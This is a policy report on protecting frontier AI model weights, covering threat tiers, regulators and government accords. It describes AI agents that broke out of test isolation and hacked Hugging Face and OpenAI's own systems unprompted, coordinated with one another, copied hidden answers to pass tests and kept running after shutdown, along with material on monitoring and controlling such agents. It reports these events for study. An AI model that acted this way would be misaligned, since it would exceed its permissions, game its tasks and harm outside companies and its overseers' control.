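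The effect on research is more contentious. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers would sooner join a startup than move to rural North Dakota for a secret project. Nevo replied that SL5 doesn't require this. He said most work at an AI company doesn't involve reading the full weights, so the harshest rules would affect only small groups. He also thinks a project needs SL5 only if it is important enough to need protection from a state's top-priority operations.

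Nevo's argument is sound for weights, but the draft standard would affect more people than his argument suggests. Only the Weight Enclaves hold covered models, but every place where someone can use the wider network has to be in a Red Zone, with no phones, wireless devices or video calls. Much of the company's ordinary research on its best models would take place in Red Zones. The draft allows them in city offices, including in San Francisco, which partly answers Ball's point about North Dakota. Protecting insights as well would bring still more staff under strict rules, because far more people need to know how a model works than need to copy it.

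Thiergart, who wants developers to reach SL5, shares some of the sceptics' concerns. She said in 2025 that government clearances were too slow for the industry and that the usual degree of compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. Many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and she thought companies couldn't replace them. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and warns that investigators might be unable to complete background checks on many of them. The draft standard doesn't yet explain how to vet foreign citizens to an equivalent level.

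These are mostly judgements rather than measurements, and Anthropic hasn't published a figure from its own tests. SL5 might slow research by a few percent or by half, and a developer's decision could easily depend on the difference.

Estimates of how far developers have to go are informal too. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. She based this on her dealings with the companies, which don't publish their levels. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also puts most of them at SL2 to SL3 and says SL5 could take five years of research and development. Thiergart thought the infrastructure had to be ready in one to two years, but she was describing what was needed rather than predicting when it would be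 ready.

Neither estimate is an audit, and Thiergart's predates Anthropic's recent work on isolated networks. If they are roughly right, most developers were still working towards protection against operations with budgets of up to $1 million, while the attacker in the draft standard has up to $1 billion.

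## AI systems as attackers and as insiders, 2025 to 2026

RAND's tiers describe an attacking operation by its people, time, money, infrastructure and access. People, time and money used to rise together, because a large operation needed many skilled staff and had to pay them for months. They are now less closely linked because AI systems do part of the skilled work. In July 2026, AI systems broke into an outside company although nobody had told them to, so threat statements may also need to cover the developer's own models.

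### More work from fewer people

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

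Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, ten of them can do the work of 50 to 100. Measured by headcount, that could move an operation from the top of OC3 to the top of OC4. The calculation is rough, because an hour of Claude's work may not equal an hour of a specialist's. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

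The group relied mostly on open-source tools, and Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less well-funded groups might now be able to run attacks on this scale. The campaign doesn't demonstrate that, since this group was well resourced. The group also had to use Claude through Anthropic, which closed its accounts. Someone running stolen weights would not face that risk.

### What an attacker still has to provide

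| What the tiers count | What AI can add | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Skilled technical work at all hours | Someone to bribe, recruit or plant inside the company |
| Time | Faster work on several targets at once | Months or years for a planted employee to gain trust and access |
| Money | Cheaper technical work | Computing power, bribes and equipment |
| Infrastructure | New tools and newly found software flaws | Hidden access and supply-chain footholds from earlier operations |
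| Access and legal powers | Very little | Physical entry, or the power to make a local company cooperate |

AI would therefore change some of RAND's scores much more than others. RAND scores OC3 at 2 and OC4 at 4 for having many undiscovered software flaws ready to use. A model that finds such flaws could narrow that gap. It would do little to help an OC3 group get an agent hired or carry out an armed break-in, both of which RAND scores at 1.

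A criminal group could then match an OC4 operation in software skill and still be OC3 in everything else. A single tier number can't describe that group. Zhang treats technical sophistication, organisational capacity and money as separate attributes, which would show where the group is strong and where it is weak.

AI could make every tier more dangerous without making criminals equal to states, because intelligence services can use it too. In the exercise with the invented company, the 60-person service would also get more done with AI, and it would still have the cooperation of the authorities near the foreign data centre.

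### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how far AI models can get through simulated networks on their own. Its early simulations, which it calls cyber ranges, were small networks with no active defence, and the model started with a foothold inside. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

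AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before. A threat assessment tied to model releases could miss an improvement like this.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The range had no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrator control of the research network, and AISI gave them no login credentials.

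| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

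Those figures are within RAND's limits for OC1, the amateur tier. An amateur could afford the computing but could not easily get the version of the model that AISI used, because AISI had switched off safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public. Access to a model without safeguards may be a better measure of an attacker's strength than budget for an attack like this.

The test made the attack easier in several ways. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable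 security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

He also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models might do better with a larger budget, better tools or human help. The range results are good evidence that these models can get through a well-built network on their own, but much weaker evidence about whether they could take weights out of a network that people are watching.

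### What OpenAI meant by Critical

OpenAI had reached a similar view of Astra from its own tests when it designated the model Critical on 1 September. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

One of OpenAI's tests used 20 serious browser flaws that had become public between June and August, because Astra's training data might have included older ones. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

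If an attacker can use a model to look for an undiscovered browser flaw, RAND's illustrative price of $500,000 is no longer a reliable guide to who can obtain one. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the cost of finding these flaws, so the new price is unclear. OpenAI has a commercial interest in its model's reputation, but AISI's later result gives outside support for the company's general conclusion.

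For now, safeguards keep much of this ability from ordinary users. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited cyber help, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Refusals protect less once someone has the weights, because that person can train the model to stop refusing. Similar abilities also spread through open-weight models. AISI found that these models lagged the best closed models by six to ten months through most of 2025, and that the gap has since shrunk.

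### A threat that changes between reviews

The IAEA suggests reviewing a design basis threat every 12 to 18 months. Officials can use AISI's estimates of the length of cyber tasks that models complete to see how much AI might change in that time.

AISI defines the length of each task in a test suite as the time a human expert takes to complete it. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable.

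In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. A length that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/*d* over *m* months.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 5.9 times | 14 times |
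| 4.2 months | AISI's reading of METR's software tests | 7.2 times | 20 times |

At AISI's February rate, if officials wrote a threat statement when models could handle one-hour tasks, models would be able to handle six-hour tasks a year later and 14-hour tasks after 18 months.

The test suite is narrow and leaves out much of a real operation, including staying hidden from defenders, so a sixfold increase in task length doesn't make an attacker six times as likely to steal a model. The suite also has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

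Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the suite could no longer measure its limit properly. Zero Energy is a single range, so it gives a newer result but not a newer doubling time. It does show how abruptly a capability can appear, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and both Astra models solved it in every run they finished. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to do that, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

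The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An analysis finished at the end of December 2025 was 11 months old when the Zero Energy results came out, so it would have become outdated before even the IAEA's shorter review interval had passed. A government could specify in advance that a result like Zero Energy would trigger an early review.

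More frequent reviews help with software settings and staff procedures, which a company can change in weeks, but not with chips or buildings, which take years. For those, officials would have to plan from the start for attackers with better AI than anyone has today. The IAEA's method allows for attackers who become stronger over time, but officials can't determine how large that allowance should be from a trend in test suite results.

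### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It ran them as agents, meaning each model had tools and worked without step-by-step instructions. The agents ran in isolated test environments, with some safeguards turned off so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved.

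From 8 July, agents got past the isolation and reached the internet. They looked for answers at Hugging Face, using previously unknown flaws and login credentials already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

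Nobody had asked the models to attack. OpenAI said they were trying to solve the test and had no malicious intent, and Fortune (2026) found support for this in Hugging Face's account. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but believed they also needed to satisfy a further check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the intrusion gained those agents nothing.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the same test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face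 disclosed it.

METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore depends largely on OpenAI.

This attacker would be hard to place in any threat statement written before 2026. It had no members, salaries or sponsor, and officials who exclude attackers without a motive would have excluded it. OpenAI concluded that organisations should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. The incident is good evidence for this because Hugging Face was a real company with working defences. It doesn't show how often such an attack would happen with normal safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack surrounding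 systems could fall more than 100-fold when it used the instructions and software it gives customers.

### The model as an insider

Agents in OpenAI's tests also attacked OpenAI. By 19 July they had gained administrator control of a group of research machines and reached credentials for the service that stores cloud secrets. They began with a shared login that OpenAI had given them for an internal service that supplies software packages, and a nuclear regulator would call a person with such authorized access an insider.

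OpenAI now plans for two dangers from models with Astra's cyber abilities. A malicious user could misuse the model, or the model could act without authorisation, during development as well as after release. The company is also putting much more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Its new research systems account for the possibility that any single task or machine has been compromised.

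Some nuclear security categories apply easily to AI agents. The IAEA separates active insiders from passive ones, who only pass on information. An agent that leaves a stolen password where other agents can find it is a passive insider, and an agent that uses the password is an active one.

None of the usual human motives explains what the agents did. Their training explains it better. OpenAI found that one agent had been rewarded for copying a hidden answer, and that probing of off-limits systems became more common during a training run behind the main model. The closest human case is an employee who breaks the rules to meet a target, and background checks are poor at finding such people.

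A developer can instead test behaviour directly. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks along with decoy systems that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI built this test around an incident it had already studied, so Astra's result rules out a known problem and is weaker evidence about new ones.

The NRC's original design basis threat for sabotage included one insider acting alone. For AI, it is safer to assume that several insiders will work together. Agents working on separate tasks set up a shared message board, divided the work and passed on what they found. When one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

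The draft SL5 standard uses a two-person rule for any operation on the weights. The rule is weaker if an AI agent asks to move the weights and a copy of the same model approves, because both may make the same mistake. The second approval would have to come from a person or a substantially different system.

In other respects a model is easier to manage than an employee. Its developer can record everything it does and read much of its reasoning, and OpenAI found that the agents were often explicit about cheating. The developer can also remove every copy. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, though it found one more version still running six days later.

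Nuclear security has no category for a model that copies its own weights, because uranium can't take part in a theft. Some protections still work, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, which slows the copying whether a spy, an engineer or the model starts it.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same systems, and AISI notes that they have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. OpenAI used its own models to search its infrastructure for weaknesses after July, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse data from the 2025 spying campaign. A frontier developer has a particular advantage because it can search its own network for flaws with a new model before outsiders can use it.

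It is unclear whether this favours defenders overall. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful route while a defender has to guard all of them, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would benefit more, at least in the short term. Defenders also need to trust a tool before they let it change a live system, whereas attackers can tolerate more mistakes.

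AISI's ranges have no active defenders, which is the best reason not to read them as forecasts of real thefts. OpenAI's experience weakens that argument somewhat, because the company had monitoring and incident responders. Its tools raised alerts before the intrusion, but staff misjudged what they were seeing. OpenAI's automatic review system, in which one model checks another's actions, was not running during the original tests. OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

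Sandia's timing method still applies to an attacker this fast. Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in hours, and OpenAI took days to connect its own alerts to the intrusion. Developers can respond faster, as the NCSC advises in telling organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. They can also add delays that software skill can't remove, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data.

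## Who should set the threat assumptions for AI

The state writes the design basis threat for a nuclear site, but AI developers have mostly decided for themselves which attackers to defend against. An industry standards group, a civilian regulator, an intelligence or security agency, or an international organisation could decide instead. The ratings below are rough judgements of how well each would do this.

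| Who sets the threat | Access to secret intelligence | Technical knowledge | Independence from those who pay | Speed | Public accountability | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low | High | None | High | Low | Only over itself |
| Industry standards group | Low | High | Low | Medium | Low | Can expel members |
| Civilian regulator | Medium, through other agencies | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High, if the law grants it |
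| Intelligence or security agency | High | High on attacks, lower on AI development | High | Medium | Low | Low over private companies |
| International body | Only what states share | Medium | Medium | Very low | Low | Low |

A developer knows its own network better than any official does and can revise its threat statement in a week, but it has a conflict of interest because it pays for the defences against every attacker it adds. An industry group has the same knowledge and the same conflict. An intelligence agency knows far more about the attackers and doesn't pay for the defences, but it can't publish most of its reasons.

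A civilian regulator can hold public consultations and fine companies, but it has to get its intelligence from other agencies and would have to hire many of its engineers from the industry it regulates. An international body would have the hardest job. The IAEA publishes a method and leaves each state to define its own design basis threat. An AI equivalent could probably do little more, because a state won't share what it knows about a rival's spies with an organisation to which the rival belongs.

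### What RAND found in other industries

RAND has also studied how governments and industry groups get companies to follow security rules. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare American rules for industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and card payments. They identify four elements that a system of such rules needs, and find that companies comply less when any of them is weak.

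| Element | In nuclear power | A failure in another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and institutional capacity | The NRC, with legal authority over every operator | The health department lost 30 percent of its investigators for patient-data rules between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose |
| Security requirements | Safeguards that an operator must have to keep its licence | The homeland security department went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants |
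| Verification | Operators report security events, and the NRC concentrates inspections on repeated or serious ones | Defence contractors vouched for their own security, and audits in 2019 found that they had not consistently installed the required controls |
| Enforcement | The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence, and it publishes violations | Some electricity companies ignored voluntary standards, and Congress added penalties in 2005 |

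These elements mostly determine whether companies follow the rules, so a regulator could have all four and still require protection against the wrong attacker. Mitch and colleagues also couldn't establish which system produces the best security, because too little is public about how well the regulated companies protect themselves.

They sketch four options for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to protect them against sophisticated state attackers. These developers would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and let government specialists test their defences. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, and the regulator could halt training.

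The second option would apply only to developers that want to sell to the federal government, and they would have to pass a security assessment before doing so. In the third, an industry consortium would write the standards and certify its members, with government representatives attending but not voting. The fourth relies on voluntary cooperation, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies vet their staff.

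Mitch and colleagues give their highest security rating to the strictest option, which is mandatory, but its performance standards aim for roughly RAND's SL3 and SL4. The purchasing option would cover fewer developers, but it would hold a few of them to a higher standard, the equivalent of SL5, for models that handle the most sensitive government secrets. A threat statement would have to specify the attacker tier, because "sophisticated state attackers" could mean an operation in either of RAND's top two tiers.

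### Who does what now

In the United States, the NSA has the role closest to setting threat assumptions for AI. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

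The order therefore lets the NSA, an intelligence agency, decide which models are dangerous, but not which attackers their developers must keep out. It also bars the use of its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence. Because there is no licence to withdraw, the NSA's decision has much less force than an NRC rule.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers submit voluntarily. In May 2026 the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to take part, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026), but the details later disappeared from the department's website. CAISI is a natural place to keep technical knowledge about models. Mitch and colleagues think the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may be a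 better contact for developers when the work depends on secret intelligence.

The NSA also has an AI security centre, and developers' frameworks draw on its 2024 guidance on running AI systems securely, among other standards. People interviewed by Mitch and colleagues in early 2025 complained that developers had too many government contacts and sometimes received information that was no use to them. The 2026 order may not reduce the number of contacts, since it divides the work on frontier models among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the Commerce Department and others advising.

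In the European Union, the AI Office receives developers' frameworks, but each developer specifies which attackers to defend against. Britain has AISI to test models and the NCSC to advise defenders. Britain could adapt its civil nuclear arrangement by having the government write the threat assumptions and a separate regulator check how developers use them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

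The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. These commitments cover models that could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, or break into systems by themselves. They don't specify which attackers a company must be able to stop from stealing its weights, so a developer could follow all four and still be vulnerable to theft by a criminal group.

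Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. Two auditors could therefore approve two companies after quite different tests. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy.

The companies met administration officials again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are in place.

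A change of government can also weaken voluntary promises. In November 2024, after Trump's election, a reporter asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety pledges they had made to President Biden. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some explicitly said they would. Others may have kept their pledges without saying so, but a threat statement is of little use if a developer can quietly abandon it after an election.

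The accord says that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, already includes many of the same principles. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the Director of National Intelligence. The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around 1 February 2027. With access to intelligence from every agency, the force would be well placed to commission a national threat assessment for AI developers.

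The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. An industry group that set common threat assumptions would face a similar risk, because competitors would be agreeing on how much each should spend on security. Threat assumptions set by the government would largely avoid that problem.

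### Where the company's duty ends

The NRC limits the threat a nuclear power plant must defend against to what private guards can reasonably be expected to stop. The same test gives a less obvious limit for an AI developer, because a company needs no special legal powers to isolate a network, limit outgoing data or require two people to approve copying the weights.

An AI company needs the state to provide warnings, vet people against intelligence files and act against attackers abroad. It therefore makes sense for the two to divide the work by type as well as by the attackers' strength, with the company building the defences inside its own network and buildings.

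IFP's proposal for reaching SL5 covers much of the work that would fall to the state. Intelligence agencies would send developers regular and emergency reports on plots to steal or sabotage their models. CISA and the defence department's vetting agency would develop screening for staff with sensitive access. The screening might require exceptions to employment law, and the proposal cites the NRC as a precedent for them.

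Deciding who should pay is harder. In the 1960s the AEC reasoned that all citizens should share the cost of defence against foreign enemies. But developers choose to build these models and profit from them, so taxpayers may object to paying for their security. There is a case for charging developers for ordinary protection and sharing the cost of defending against a major state.

How companies and the state split the cost of security affects what companies will say about the threat. Suppose stopping a 60-person operation costs $200 million a year and stopping a 600-person operation costs $500 million. If a company pays for protection against up to 60 attackers and the state pays for the rest, the company pays $200 million and the state pays $300 million. If the company persuades officials to lower its limit to 20 attackers, and protection at that level costs $80 million, the company saves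 $120 million a year and the state has to pay that much more.

A fixed split would remove this incentive. If the company paid 40 percent of the total, its bill would be $200 million wherever officials set its limit. It could still save money by persuading officials that no attacker would send 600 people, so they would have to finish their assessment before discussing costs with the company.

The state also has to provide the protection it promises. For each attacker above the company's limit, the threat statement should name the agency responsible and its budget. If no agency has the money to help stop 600 people from stealing the weights, the government has in effect accepted that risk, and a minister should have to acknowledge this in a signed document.

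### Keeping the details secret from attackers but not from auditors

An AI threat statement could be partly secret, like nuclear threat statements, and have three versions. The public version would give the RAND attacker tier, such as OC4, and the date of the last review. Engineers and testers would receive a restricted version with the number of attackers and their budget, time and methods. The government would keep the intelligence behind these assumptions in a secret version.

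Attackers would learn very little from a published tier. A foreign intelligence service might learn that a developer had planned for an attack by about 100 people and assign 200, but it would learn nothing about how the developer guards its weights. Publication would also let the public see if officials lowered the requirement from OC4 to OC3.

The restricted version is harder to share. Mitch and colleagues suggest security clearances for some of a company's staff, or "tearlines", which are summaries that give the main signs of a threat without revealing the source. Clearances allow more detailed sharing, but cleared staff can't pass the information on to most colleagues and must read it in a secure room, which newer AI companies may not have.

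Clearances would be a particular problem for developers with many foreign staff, because those staff might not be allowed to see the threat they were designing against. The NRC avoids some of this difficulty by treating the details of its power-plant threat as sensitive but unclassified. An AI regulator could do the same with the restricted version and check each recipient's need to see it, though this would make a leak more likely.

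Auditors from outside the agency could then compare all three versions with the intelligence, ask why officials had removed an attacker, and publish their conclusions without the secret numbers. GAO's 2006 audit of the NRC showed that this can work. Such an audit can reveal that officials weakened the assumed threat because of cost, but not whether the intelligence was right.

### The home state as a possible attacker

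A threat statement written by the NSA would probably not list the agency itself as a threat. That omission could matter to a developer's foreign customers, who may worry about American spying, and to anyone who fears that officials might use a model without its developer's restrictions. A threat statement can cover secret or unauthorised access, but disputes over lawful orders to hand over the weights are a matter for courts and legislators, and no security measure can settle them.

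One solution is to describe what attackers can do without saying who they are, as the NRC does. A hardware limit on outgoing data would slow an American agency's hackers as much as a foreign agency's.

But the home state has advantages over a foreign state. It can pressure a company's suppliers, and if it helps vet the staff, it may learn which of them have debts or secrets. The company should therefore keep some defences that the government doesn't supply or control. For example, it could buy one of its encryption devices from a manufacturer in another country and have its own staff approve any movement of the weights.

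Government security tests, such as the quarterly attacks IFP proposes, create a similar problem. The agencies know how a major state attacks, but they would also learn the best ways to break into every leading developer. An independent observer could attend the tests and require the agencies to report each flaw to the developer, but couldn't be sure that an agency had reported everything it found.

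The government itself could leak, so the June order's framework places cybersecurity, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements on official access to covered models. Any threat statement should also apply to government systems that hold a copy of the weights.

### When another country prepares for a weaker attacker

Suppose developers in two countries have equally dangerous models. The first country requires strong protection, so its model has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year. The second assumes weaker attackers, and its model has a 40 percent chance. If the two thefts are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one model is 43 percent.

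Halving the first country's risk lowers the combined figure only to about 42 percent, while halving the second country's risk lowers it to 24 percent. The first country would therefore do more for its own safety by helping the second improve its security than by improving its own.

This calculation assumes that a thief values both models equally. A country with a much better model still has good reason to protect it, since the weaker one would not be a full substitute. Strong protection also guards against sabotage, which remains a threat even if a thief has already stolen a model elsewhere. But if the models are similar, a low standard in one country undermines much of the benefit of a high standard in another.

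Mitch and colleagues describe the same problem in electricity, where one company's poor security can threaten a whole grid, and in card payments. Industry groups in both sectors set common standards, but their members had to work together every day, and rival AI developers don't depend on each other in that way. Mitch and colleagues also note that strict American rules could help competitors in China that didn't face similar ones.

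The United States and China both have reasons to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists and criminals, so they could agree that every developer should at least be secure against OC3. A similar agreement on OC4 or OC5 would be much harder, because each government would be committing to help keep its own spies out. An international body could start with OC3 and publish a common method for testing whether developers are secure against it.

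Many developers also keep weights in more than one country. A developer's home country could require the same protection wherever the weights are stored, but it would need the host country's permission to send inspectors. If the host country refused, the developer might have to keep its most dangerous models at home.

### Dividing the job

No single candidate in the table is good at every part of this work, so it makes sense to divide it.

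| Stage | Who would do it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the attackers | Intelligence and security agencies | They finish before developers comment on cost |
| Write the threat statement | A civilian regulator, with a minister or cabinet secretary responsible for it | Officials record every change and the reason for it |
| Comment and design the protection | Developers | They can challenge the threat but cannot change it |
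| Test the protection | An independent body | Developers pay a common fee and do not choose their testers |
| Enforce the result | The civilian regulator | It can fine a developer or stop its work on a covered model |

In the United States, the NSA and other intelligence agencies could write the assessment, and an expanded CAISI could turn it into a threat statement. Congress would have to pass a law first, because both the June order and the accord are voluntary.

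The independent body should sometimes test developers against attackers stronger than those in the threat statement. Losing to these attackers wouldn't count as failing, but the result would show officials how much protection a developer has beyond the stated threat. The testers need good tools as well as independence. In the card-payment industry, researchers found that some approved scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security flaws still received certificates.

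Regulatory capture is still a risk, especially since so few companies know how frontier models work. In May, Trump postponed an earlier version of the June order after what *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes as an overnight pressure campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before its release to other partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30.

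Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the 30-day limit as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation, so the change doesn't prove that companies got their way. But a binding threat statement would probably attract even more pressure than this voluntary scheme has. Dividing the job would make a politically motivated reduction easier to see, though a president could still order one.

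A European hospital might not trust a certificate based on a secret American threat statement. The regulator could let auditors from allied countries read the restricted version, and the certificate could name the public tier the developer met. These steps might satisfy a customer worried about criminals, but probably not one worried about American intelligence agencies.

Security rules can be slow to revise, and the laws behind them can lapse. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical-plant rules expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce them. AI developers would need a way to respond to new attacks without waiting for a full review or a new law.

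Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes an incident regime modelled partly on the NRC. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a detailed argument that it doesn't threaten national security. The developer would then have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened the argument, even a harmless one. The agency could investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

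This would allow quick changes between reviews of the threat statement. But Ortega focuses on models that the public can already use, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal tests. The reporting duty would have to begin during development to cover a similar incident.

Security rules are often hardest on small companies. Many American businesses with fewer than 50 employees say that cybersecurity requirements are a serious barrier to defence work, and the government offers some of them free advice and training. A small AI developer could rent space in a data centre that already meets the standard instead of building its own.

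Exempting small companies would be risky, since their models can be just as attractive to thieves. It would be better to base the requirements on what the model can do. The strictest option in Mitch and colleagues' study uses the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth of that in two years. It would then fall into a lower tier with weaker security requirements, even though it was just as dangerous.
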